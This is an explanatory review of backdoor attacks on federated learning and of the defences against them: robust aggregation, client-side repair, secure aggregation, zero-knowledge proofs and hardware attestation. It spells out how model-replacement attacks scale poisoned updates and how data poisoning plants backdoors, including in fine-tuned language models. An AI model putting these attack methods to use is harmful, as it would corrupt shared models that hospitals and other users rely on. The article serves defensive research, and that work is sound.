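# Trust assumptions in defences against backdoors in federated learning: what hardware and cryptographic attestation can guarantee

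## How does a backdoor enter a federated model, and what is attestation?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the change in the model's parameters, called its update. A central server averages the updates into the shared model and sends the result out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and designed it for phones, whose data is useful for training but often too private to copy to a data centre. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google later used it to train next-word prediction for Android, Apple used it for its QuickType keyboard, and other groups use it to train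 on the medical records of several hospitals.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot directly tell whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Most defences inspect the updates or the finished model, and they have to make assumptions about the clients, such as that most are honest or that their data look alike. Cryptography and trusted hardware might replace some of those assumptions with evidence. One form of such evidence is remote attestation, in which a machine proves to a distant party which program it has loaded.

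### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server first picks clients from those that currently qualify; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program. Each runs the program on its own data. The server then collects the updates, sometimes dropping stragglers, and finally applies their aggregate to the shared model.

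That last step has a simple formula. Let G stand for the parameters of the global model at the start of the round, Lᵢ for the parameters that client i has after local training, and n for the number of clients in the round. The next global model is

G′ = G + (δ/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where the sum runs over the n clients. Each difference Lᵢ − G is one update. The factor δ, the global learning rate, sets how much of the average update the server applies, and with δ = 1 the new model is exactly the average of the local ones. The formula follows Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, a backdoor defence, and it gives every client the same weight. The usual rule gives more weight to clients with more data, which invites a malicious client to lie about how much data it has.

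In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues put a typical population at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round. A given device will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server has no identifier for addressing it. In each round, 5% or more of the participating devices fail or drop out. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round.

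Which defences are practical depends a good deal on the setting. A dozen hospitals can sign contracts and buy the same model of server, but nobody can vet a hundred million phones. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argued in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that with millions of clients it is impossible to ensure that none is malicious.

### What counts as a backdoor

Suppose a classifier with parameters G gives the label f(x, G) to an input x. The attacker picks a set I of triggered inputs and a target label T. Rieger and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model G\* such that

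f(x, G\*) = T if x is in I, and f(x, G\*) = f(x, G) if it is not,

where G is the model that the same training would have produced without the attack. The second half of the definition is what makes a backdoor hard to notice. Anyone who tests G\* on ordinary data gets the clean model's answers, so the usual sign of sabotage, a drop in quality, never appears.

A pixel trigger is a mark that someone adds to an image, such as a small red rectangle, and the backdoored model labels every image containing that mark as a bird. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model labelled cars with racing stripes as birds and was meant to still recognise other cars. Semantic triggers are harder to defend against because nobody has to tamper with the input when the model is in use, so any honest user who photographs a striped car sets off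 the backdoor.

Real attacks only approximate the definition, so papers report two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the target label. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review of backdoors that several clients plant together, excludes from the attack success rate any input whose true label is already T. Counting those inputs can make a failed attack look partly successful. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried plain data poisoning with a pixel trigger and *bird* as the target, the attack success rate was 10% even though the attack had no effect, because a tenth of the images showed birds.

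### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls a client can poison the data, the model or both. Data poisoning changes the training examples but leaves the training code alone. For example, the attacker adds pictures of striped cars labelled *bird*, runs the official program and sends the resulting update. Model poisoning changes the training procedure or the update. The attacker can change the learning rate, add a term to the loss function that keeps the update close to what a detector classifies as normal, or edit the parameters directly. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for these attacks, makes the same distinction and notes that the two can be combined. The distinction matters for attestation because a check on the program can expose a client that replaced the program, but not one that ran the correct program on bad data.

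Data poisoning by a single client is weak against averaging, because the other clients' updates dilute the poisoned one and later rounds overwrite what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a stronger attack, which they called model replacement, that exploits the averaging formula.

Say that the attacker wants the next global model to be X, a model that works normally apart from the backdoor. The other clients in the round submit honest updates. Near the end of training these are small, because, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) also assumes, an honest client then returns roughly the model it received, and what differences remain tend to cancel. The formula reduces to G′ ≈ G + (δ/n)(L − G), where L is the attacker's submission. Setting G′ equal to X and solving for L gives

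L ≈ G + (n/δ)(X − G).

With n = 100 and δ = 1, the values in the paper's image experiments, the attacker submits about G + 100(X − G). If a parameter is at 0.50 and the attacker wants it at 0.52, the attacker submits 2.50, an update of 2.00 instead of 0.02. The server then divides the update by 100, which cancels the attacker's scaling and moves the parameter to 0.52, so the backdoor survives the averaging.

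In the original paper, n counts all 100 clients, although only 10 take part in each round, and the server divides the sum of their ten updates by 100. In the notation used above, n counts only the clients in the round, so the same experiment has n = 10 and δ = 0.1. The factor n/δ is 100 in both notations.

A single submission of this kind immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% with no loss of main-task accuracy, though the rate then gradually declined. Data poisoning alone failed in the same test. With repeated attempts on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. For a word-prediction model trained on the posts of some 80,000 Reddit users, 8 malicious clients using model replacement were enough for a 50% success rate. The paper gives two figures for what data poisoning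 would need to match this: 400 clients in its introduction and 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) in its results.

This attack dates from 2018. In its basic form, it uses an update a hundred times the normal size, which stands out if the server can see it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an obvious remedy called clipping, in which the server shrinks any update above a size limit, but also considers attackers who train within that limit. Attackers can also send more updates. Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration where they measured the effect, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. In one setting, a single attacker that attacked four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the success rate of four attackers. Splitting the trigger among the attackers, which earlier papers had credited with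 the gain, mattered much less.

### Signatures, hashes and commitments

Evidence about what a client did starts from a few cryptographic tools. A digital signature ties a message to a pair of related keys, one of which the signer keeps private. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies that the private key generates the signature and the public key verifies it. The recipient can then check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain party or device.

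NIST pairs each of its signature algorithms with an approved hash function. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the input gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A signer can therefore sign the hash of a model instead of its many gigabytes of data, and anyone who receives the model can hash it again and compare the result with the signed hash.

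A valid signature on an update shows that the holder of a particular key signed those exact values. An attacker with a registered key can produce a valid signature for a poisoned update.

A commitment fixes data without revealing them. To commit to a dataset d, a client picks a long random number r and publishes c = H(d, r), where H is a hash function. The client can later open the commitment by revealing d and r, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. The client cannot open c to a different dataset, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash. An outsider cannot recover d from c. If the hash did not include r, an outsider could hash every plausible value of d until one matched. The commitment holds the client to the dataset it chose, even if that dataset is poisoned.

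### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for every word. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so the changed parameters reveal which words the user typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a protocol that lets it see only that sum.

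The clients hide their values with masks that cancel when the server adds the messages together. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts, modulo a fixed number. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9 and calculate modulo 100. The first and second share the mask 30, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 55. The first client sends 5 + 30 + 12 = 47. The second sends 7 − 30 + 55 = 32. The third sends 9 − 12 − 55 = −58, which is 42 modulo 100. Each message looks random to the server, but the three add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. A real update has millions of entries, and the clients mask each one.

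When a phone drops out, however, its masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits its mask secrets into shares and distributes them among the others, so that any large enough group can rebuild them. But a server that wrongly declares a client missing could gather the shares and unmask an update that did arrive. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask that each client adds independently. For any client, the server may request shares of either the pairwise masks or the second mask, and honest clients never provide both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, it increases traffic by a factor of 1.73.

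The protocol protects the privacy of honest clients against an over-curious server. Its designers assumed that every client follows the rules, and no step checks the update that a client masks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither see the inflated update nor trace it to a sender.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol lets someone prove that they know a secret number x. The prover has published y = gˣ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, chosen so that nobody can practically recover x from y. The prover picks a random k and sends t = gᵏ. The verifier replies with a random challenge c. The prover answers with s = k + cx, and the verifier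 checks that gˢ equals t·yᶜ.

A cheating prover who does not know x can prepare for one challenge guessed in advance, but not for two. Anyone who can give correct answers s₁ and s₂ to different challenges c₁ and c₂ for the same t can compute x = (s₁ − s₂)/(c₁ − c₂). The range of possible challenges is so large that a correct guess is very unlikely. The random k hides x inside s. A verifier who follows the rules could produce the same kind of transcript alone, by choosing s and c first and then calculating a t to fit, so the transcript contains no information about x.

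Proofs about machine learning are much longer but rest on the same ideas. The prover commits to the hidden values, writes the computation as a list of additions and multiplications, and proves that the committed values satisfy every line. The prover usually computes the challenge by hashing its earlier messages, so the proof is a single file and needs no back-and-forth. A client could prove that its committed update is below a size limit, which would rule out the hundredfold update without revealing the client's update to anybody. More ambitiously, it could prove that the update came from running the prescribed training steps on a dataset it has also committed to.

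### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides the same kind of assurance in a different way. It is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this isolation as holding even against the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A program inside a TEE is called an enclave. Well-known TEEs include Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

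An enclave can perform secure aggregation without masks. Clients send it their updates, and it releases only the sum. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) lists less work for clients as one advantage. Google has also moved the computation of updates off the phone for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the system of Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data, and only programs in a public log can process it, inside TEEs on the server side. A client therefore cannot inflate an update, but it still supplies the data. The same paper notes that current TEEs have known security limitations.

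Isolation is of little use to a remote party that cannot tell an enclave from an ordinary program imitating one, and remote attestation is meant to solve this problem. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework from the internet standards body IETF, supplies the usual vocabulary. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the Evidence, and a Relying Party decides whether to trust the Attester. For example, a hospital's computer can be the Attester while the federated-learning server acts as both Verifier and Relying Party, a combination that *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) allows.

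The server first sends the hospital's computer a fresh random number, called a nonce. A valid report must incorporate this nonce, so it must have been produced after the server sent the number. Without the nonce, the computer could send an old report from before somebody corrupted it.

The measurement is a hash of the code and configuration with which the TEE started, so a training program with one altered instruction has a different measurement from the official one. The TEE then puts the measurement and the nonce in an attestation report, which is signed with a hardware-protected key; *TrustMee* (2026) describes this as the typical order for software in a TEE. By design, neither the operating system nor the hospital's administrators can access the key. In many systems, the program can also include a hash of its own public key in the report, so that the server can encrypt messages that only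 this enclave can read.

The server then verifies the signature by following a chain of certificates. For example, the manufacturer's root key may certify an intermediate key, which in turn certifies the key in this particular chip. Next, the server confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Last, it compares the measurement with an expected value.

That expected value must come from a source other than the hospital. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) separates two outside roles, an Endorser (such as the chip vendor) that vouches for the key and a Reference-Value Provider that supplies the known-good measurements. The separation matters because the Attester's signature does not make a measurement true. A matching hash is useful only to the extent that someone knows what the hashed program does, so Daly and colleagues publish the source code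 in a form that outsiders can compile to get the same hash.

The measurement covers the program as it started, not the data it reads afterwards. Rieger and colleagues, who rely on attested enclaves at the clients, accept that a malicious client can feed its enclave manipulated data. Taken literally, a report that passes every check is a claim that this code was loaded on a genuine chip of this type.

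## What do defences run by the server take on trust?

The benefit of adding attestation to a defence depends on the assumptions behind that defence. Many defences against backdoors run on the server, which receives all the updates. Their designers usually assume that the attacker fully controls some clients, but that the server, the network and the remaining clients behave well.

### Seven assumptions

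Defences against backdoors in federated learning rest on some combination of these assumptions:

1. Each client is one real participant.
2. Clients train as instructed, with the prescribed program and settings.
3. Clients' training data are honest.
4. Updates arrive unaltered and fresh, so nobody has changed them on the way or sent an old one again.
5. The server combines the updates correctly and sends everyone the same model.
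6. Malicious clients are a minority.
7. The defender can see individual updates.

Most server-side defences drop assumptions 2 and 3, and allow for malicious clients that run any program on any data. They instead rely heavily on the server behaving correctly (5), malicious clients being a minority (6) and the server seeing every update (7). Assumption 6 depends on assumption 1, because an attacker who registers one computer as a thousand clients (a Sybil attack) can outnumber all other clients.

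### Krum and the trimmed mean

Plain averaging gives no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server computes any weighted sum of the submissions, one malicious participant who knows the other submissions can make the result equal any value. Model replacement exploits the same weakness with less knowledge. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way at all.)

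Their alternative, Krum, picks one update and discards the rest. The server first has to fix f, the largest number of malicious clients it expects among the n in the round. For each client's update uᵢ it then computes the score

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update. With 20 clients and f = 4, for example, the score covers the 14 nearest neighbours and ignores the five most distant updates. If all distances counted, two colluding clients could defeat the rule, because a very remote update shifts the centre of the whole set.

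Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges, under several conditions. The server is reliable, and 2f + 2 is less than n. The honest submissions, which in their setting are gradients from a single training step, are independent draws from one distribution. They must also be close together. If g is the true gradient and r is the typical distance of an honest submission from it, then r must be smaller than ‖g‖/η, where

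η² = 2 (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

For 20 clients, η is about 9.5 with four malicious clients and about 28 with eight. Honest gradients may therefore deviate from the true gradient by about a tenth of its length in the first case, but by less than a twenty-eighth in the second. Tolerating more attackers requires the honest clients to be more alike.

The trimmed mean keeps more of the updates. For each model parameter, the server sorts the clients' values, removes the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose five clients submit changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 2.00 to one parameter. The plain average is 0.416. With k = 1, the server drops 0.01 and 2.00 and gets about 0.023. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) note in *FLTrust* that k should be at least the number of malicious clients. Since 2k must also be less than the total number of clients,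 the rule again assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of this method. With n clients, m training examples per client and a malicious share α, the error is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order

α/√m + 1/√(nm).

Adding honest clients shrinks only the second term. The damage in the first term remains unless each client has more data. The result also assumes that extreme values are rare among honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under a weaker assumption, which limits only how widely the gradients vary, the trimmed mean can do worse than the best possible method by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters, or 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

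These proofs show that training still arrives at a good model, but they don't rule out backdoors, because a backdoored model is by definition good on ordinary inputs. Trimming also doesn't remove an attacker's values if they stay inside the honest range. Even against plain sabotage, the rules are weaker than the proofs might suggest. When Cao and colleagues tested an attack tailored to Krum on images of handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 0.10 to 0.90.

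### FLAME

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is designed specifically to defend against backdoors. A backdoored model can differ from honest clients' models in direction, in length or in neither. Model replacement, for instance, produces a submission that points in a fairly normal direction but is far too long. FLAME therefore combines three steps.

The server first compares the directions of the clients' models. For two models with parameter vectors Wᵢ and Wⱼ, the cosine distance is

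c(i, j) = 1 − (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. A clustering algorithm groups models that are close by this measure, and the server removes the outliers. The algorithm works out the number of clusters from the data. With a fixed number, an attacker could plant so many different backdoors that one of them had to share a cluster with honest models.

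Next, the server clips any update that is too long. Finally, it adds random noise to the aggregate to remove any remaining backdoor. Noise alone could remove backdoors, but the amount needed would make the model worse at its ordinary task. The first two steps exist partly to reduce that amount.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that an attacker who controls the whole training process can make a malicious model arbitrarily hard to detect, so their clustering only has to catch those with the most effect. They assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but controls fewer than half of the clients and nothing on the server. Without a majority of honest clients, the server could not tell which cluster to keep.

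### FLTrust

Cao and colleagues wanted a defence that could survive a malicious majority. In FLTrust the server collects a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round to get its own update u₀. Each client's update then receives a trust score

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An update at 60° to the server's has a score of 0.5. One at 90° or more has a score of zero and drops out. The server rescales every remaining update to the length of u₀, which takes care of hundredfold updates, and computes the average weighted by trust score.

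In FLTrust's tests, a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples was enough. When 60% of clients colluded in an attack tailored to FLTrust, the error rate on handwritten digits was 0.04, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. But that attack aimed to make the model worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor.

FLTrust thus does not need assumption 6, and its attack model includes fake clients, which assumption 1 rules out. Instead, it needs clean and representative data on the server. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company can have staff label examples by hand, and mention that Google's employees typed on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset. Their proof holds for any number of malicious clients, but it requires the root dataset and the clients' data to come from the same distribution. It also requires a strongly convex loss function (roughly, one shaped like a single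 bowl), which neural networks do not have. The bound on the remaining error grows with the number of parameters and shrinks only as the root dataset grows, so it is very loose for a large network with 100 root examples.

The root dataset also contains no triggers, so a malicious update that improves the ordinary task while adding a backdoor can still point in roughly the same direction as u₀ and receive a good score.

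### Why unusual data look malicious

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Clients' data are usually non-IID. For example, a children's hospital and a cancer clinic see different patients, so their model updates will differ even if both train honestly.

Differences between honest clients' updates can closely resemble a backdoor. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, describe a participant whose data come mostly from one class. Its honest update shifts the model's decisions towards that class, as would a backdoor targeting that class. They study training without a server, where neighbours examine each other's models, but a server has the same difficulty telling the two apart. A strict filter excludes honest clients with unusual data, and loosening it to include them makes an attacker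 harder to detect.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *FedSurrogate* by training image classifiers with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on IID and non-IID data. With AlignIns, a defence that compares the directions and signs of updates, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.26% with IID data but 60.67% with non-IID data. AlignIns did well in both cases on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so uneven data do not always defeat such a defence.

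FLAME stopped the backdoors on non-IID data, with an average attack success rate of 1.79% on CIFAR-10. But it also flagged about 32% of the honest clients (roughly five of the sixteen), and main-task accuracy fell from 90.05% under plain averaging to 83.30%. Abacha and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data. That may be only part of the explanation, because the share of honest clients flagged was almost the same on all four datasets. Removing four malicious and five honest clients leaves 11 out of 20, the smallest possible majority, so FLAME's selection rule probably contributes.

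Their own defence, FedSurrogate, looks for the signal in only five layers of the network, those where the clients' updates differ most in direction. The server clusters the clients on these layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster. It then moves clients in and out of the trusted group using scores accumulated over many rounds. For clients it still considers malicious, the server replaces the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result less weight. On CIFAR-10 the average attack success rate was 1.77%, against 81.91% without a defence, and FedSurrogate flagged at most 9.1% of honest clients in the main tests on any dataset. An attack that poisons only the most important layers raised the share of honest clients flagged to 16.4%.

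### What the 2026 defences still assume

FedSurrogate is more sophisticated than Krum but relies on much the same assumptions. Abacha and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that attackers cannot alter honest clients' updates. They also assume an uncompromised, "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

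In practice the defence needs more than a bare honest majority. With seven malicious clients out of 20, the attack success rate stayed below 2%, but it rose to about 15% with eight and 75% with nine, which is still a minority. Main-task accuracy hardly changed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the attack. The defence also assumes that the server can recognise the same client from round to round, because it accumulates scores for each one. A group of hospitals can meet that requirement, but a phone that takes part once and has no lasting identifier cannot.

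*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) cleans the model after training. Each client searches its own data for examples that look poisoned and trains a small generator network to imitate them. The server averages the generators. Once the main model is finished, the server generates suspicious images and retrains the model to give no confident answer to them, using 500 clean images to help preserve its normal behaviour. In tests with up to 40% malicious clients, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.39% to 4.04%, and accuracy fell from 81.67% to 77.88%. The clean images came from the test set, so the accuracy figure is somewhat inflated if it includes them.

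Wehbi and colleagues assume that a trusted server receives every client's update and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. They also assume that the attackers are "protocol-compliant", meaning that a malicious client may poison its data but still runs the prescribed training, including the search for poisoned examples. SCRUB-FL therefore keeps assumption 2, which most server-side defences drop. They argue that attackers comply to avoid detection and exclusion, but a client that controls its own software could ignore the protocol and send a generator that has learned nothing about the trigger.

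Their experiment also shows that "a minority" can be ambiguous. It has 100 clients, and the server picks 20 at random for each round. If 40 of the 100 are malicious, they outnumber the honest clients in about 10% of rounds, or about 30 of the 300 rounds of CIFAR-10 training. In those rounds, a defence such as FLAME would accept the attackers' updates as the majority. Such a defence needs an honest majority among the clients picked for each round, which an honest majority of all clients does not guarantee.

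Wehbi and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 67.94% for FLAME on CIFAR-10, compared with the 1.79% that Abacha and colleagues found. Unlucky rounds cannot explain the whole difference, since FLAME also did badly in the SCRUB-FL tests with only 20% malicious clients. The two studies also differ in the number of clients, the attacks and the implementation. Until somebody runs both set-ups with the same code, we can't infer much from either number about how FLAME would perform elsewhere.

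### Hidden updates cannot be inspected

All of these defences except SCRUB-FL's final cleaning step need assumption 7, that the defender can see individual updates. Secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. If three clients' values add up to 21, they could be 5, 7 and 9 or 1, 1 and 19, so the server cannot tell whether one client sent something extreme. It also cannot compute Krum's distances, sort the values for a trimmed mean or compare the direction of a client's update with that of the server's own update. Biswas and colleagues reviewed backdoor defences for federated learning and found that all of them rely in some way on a central party that can see every update in the round.

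Turning secure aggregation off lets the defences work again, but it also brings back the privacy problem. With FedSurrogate, for example, the server receives all updates in the clear and may well try to infer clients' private data from them.

When the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, it can still add noise to that sum. It can also ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client will not do so unless forced, for example by a requirement to supply a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is below the limit.

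The more ambitious option is to inspect the updates without revealing them. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. This protects the updates from a curious server, but such protocols are generally private only if the parties do not pool what they know. An enclave on the server could also inspect the updates and release only the result. Both methods change assumption 7 from "the server can see the updates" to "some trusted computation can see the updates".

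### How much of the success came from knowing the trigger?

Published results for server-side defences may also depend on information that a real defender would not have. Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested this in *When Does Trust Help?* for defences that, like FLTrust, compare clients with a trusted reference. They studied intrusion detection, in which a model classifies network traffic as benign or as a particular kind of attack. The backdoor makes the model classify traffic containing the trigger as benign.

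They trained a small neural network with ten clients, two of them malicious in the standard set-up, and repeated each experiment with six random seeds on three public datasets. The server was honest and held at least 1,024 clean samples that no client had. It knew an upper bound on the number of malicious clients but did not know the trigger. Earlier evaluations, including a previous version of their own, often took the server's clean samples from the clients' data, reported a single run or tested filters that knew the attacker's exact trigger.

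Tusar and Sazid's own defence, RepGuard, compares the internal features and outputs of each client's model on the clean samples with those of a model that the server trained. Against a moderate trigger, RepGuard left an attack success rate of 0.49. The researchers then added a check that applied the attacker's real trigger to the clean samples and penalised any client whose model responded to it. The rate fell by 0.37, to 0.12, so that much of the apparent protection came from knowing the trigger. Tusar and Sazid conclude that the near-zero rates in earlier papers on such defences rely on this knowledge. The size of the gap is uncertain because, in their other experiments with a trigger of the same strength, RepGuard's rate without that knowledge ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and results often varied widely between seeds.

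On the main dataset, with a trigger of strength 0.5, the attack success rate was 0.40 without a defence, 0.23 with FLTrust and 0.10 with RepGuard. At strength 2 and above, it was close to 1.0 with or without a defence. An attacker can therefore beat these defences by choosing a stronger trigger, although the larger change to the traffic may be easier to notice when the trigger is used.

A trigger of strength 5 also defeated every defence on the second dataset. On the third, FLTrust cut the rate from 0.999 to 0.586 and a variant of RepGuard cut it to 0.400, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Tusar and Sazid tested only network traffic datasets, with one model architecture and one family of triggers, so their results do not measure how much knowing the trigger has helped defences for images or text.

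## What do defences run by the clients take on trust?

A server that judges updates by their length and direction does so without the data that produced them. The clients have those data, so they can run a model on real examples, see which classes it confuses and compare it with earlier versions. Several defences therefore give clients part of the checking, but this includes the attacker's clients.

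How much this matters depends on which clients must run the defence properly. Some defences need only the honest clients to change how they train, so they still work if a malicious client ignores the instructions. A defence that needs every client to clean its data fails if one refuses. If clients vote on each other's models, malicious clients can lie, so the honest ones have to outvote them.

### Repairs by honest clients

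The damage from a poisoned update tends to outlast the attack. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, asked why later rounds of honest training don't simply erase it. Let d be the shift that an attack has caused in the model's parameters. After one step of honest training with learning rate η, the remaining shift is roughly

d′ = (I − ηH) d,

where I is the identity matrix and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the client's loss. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature is 2 and η is 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the shift. If there is no curvature, Hd is zero and the shift stays as it is. An attack therefore lasts when it moves the model in directions that make no difference to the honest clients' data.

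The server cannot find these flat directions, because H depends on data the server does not have. In FL-WBC, each honest client estimates them while it trains. If a parameter changes by almost the same amount in two successive steps, the curvature there is probably small, and the client adds random noise to that parameter.

Sun and colleagues tested this with ten clients per round. In about one round in ten, five of the ten were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify chosen images. When the attackers targeted a single image, neither the trimmed mean nor the median (which takes the middle value for each parameter) had undone the damage after ten rounds. With FL-WBC, the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50% within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, while accuracy dropped by less than 5%. Sun and colleagues expect the method to work against backdoors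 too, since their derivation does not depend on the attacker's goal, but their main experiments used no triggers. The repairs also had time to work between attacks, which they would not have if an attacker were present in every round and kept renewing the shift.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, tested that harder case with real backdoors. Their honest clients try to reconstruct the trigger. Each one searches for the smallest patch that makes the current global model assign its images to a target class. For an image x, the patched image is

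x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p,

where the mask m sets where and how strongly the patch covers the image, and p is the pattern on it. The search penalises large masks, because an unusually small patch that changes the answer suggests a planted trigger. The client then pastes the patch onto its own images, keeps the correct labels and trains on them together with the clean images. When the server averages the updates, this training counteracts the attackers'.

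Four of the ten clients in each round were malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLIP cut the attack success rate from 84.73% to 22.90%, but accuracy fell from 77.83% to 71.28%. The attack success rate was 91.84% with the trimmed mean and 68.70% with FLTrust. On handwritten digits, it was 0.14% with Krum and 1.93% with FLIP, and Krum's accuracy was slightly higher, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that all existing defences fail in this setting is too strong. On CIFAR-10, however, Krum's accuracy dropped to 40.29%.

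FLIP also relies on users of the finished model to reject any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold (0.4 for CIFAR-10), because the extra training makes the model less confident about triggered inputs but doesn't always correct its answer. The proof covers a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client, and it requires the reconstructed trigger to be close enough to the real one. Nobody can check this during training, because only the attacker knows the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches, not semantic triggers such as a racing stripe.

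FL-WBC and FLIP rely on having enough honest clients in each round and a server that averages correctly. Both already allow for malicious clients that submit whatever they like, so a malicious client gains nothing by skipping the defence, and attesting the clients would add little. Both work with plain averaging, so the server could keep secure aggregation switched on.

### Cleaning that every client has to do

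*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks by users who supply data to honest clients. The clients are organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model on instructions and answers collected from users, some of whom have slipped in poisoned examples. All the clients may hold poisoned data, so a server that looks for a deviant minority of clients may find none. When Zhao and colleagues spread the poison evenly over the clients, the backdoor began to appear once about 2% of the examples were poisoned and was strong at around 10%.

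Each client computes the gradient for each of its examples and applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates slow variations across a table of numbers from rapid ones. A backdoor links many different inputs to one output, which is a simpler relationship than the ordinary task and shows up mainly in the slow variations. The client can then cluster its examples.

One client's data are often not enough to identify poisoned examples reliably. Zhao and colleagues split a question-answering dataset among ten clients, poisoned 10% of each share and had every client separately run GraCeFul, a method designed for a single owner of data. In one configuration, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples and cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 86.3%. With ProtegoFed, the clients send averages of their clusters to the server, which clusters these averages again. A client whose data are mostly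 poisoned can then benefit from the others' cleaner data. Zhao and colleagues report that ProtegoFed identified 92% to 100% of poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

Defences run by the clients, such as ProtegoFed, assume that every client and the server are benign and willing to take part. A malicious client could skip the cleaning, train on its poisoned examples and submit the result, and no later step of ProtegoFed would stop it. It could also send false averages, which might mislead the server about other clients' data. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a server-side filter against malicious clients and report that the combination works, but such filters usually assume that most clients are honest and that the server can see their updates.

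SCRUB-FL has a similar weakness because it also relies on malicious clients to follow the protocol. Evidence that a client ran the cleaning program would be valuable for such defences, provided that the client also gave the program its real training data and trained only on the data that remained after cleaning.

### Voting on the averaged model

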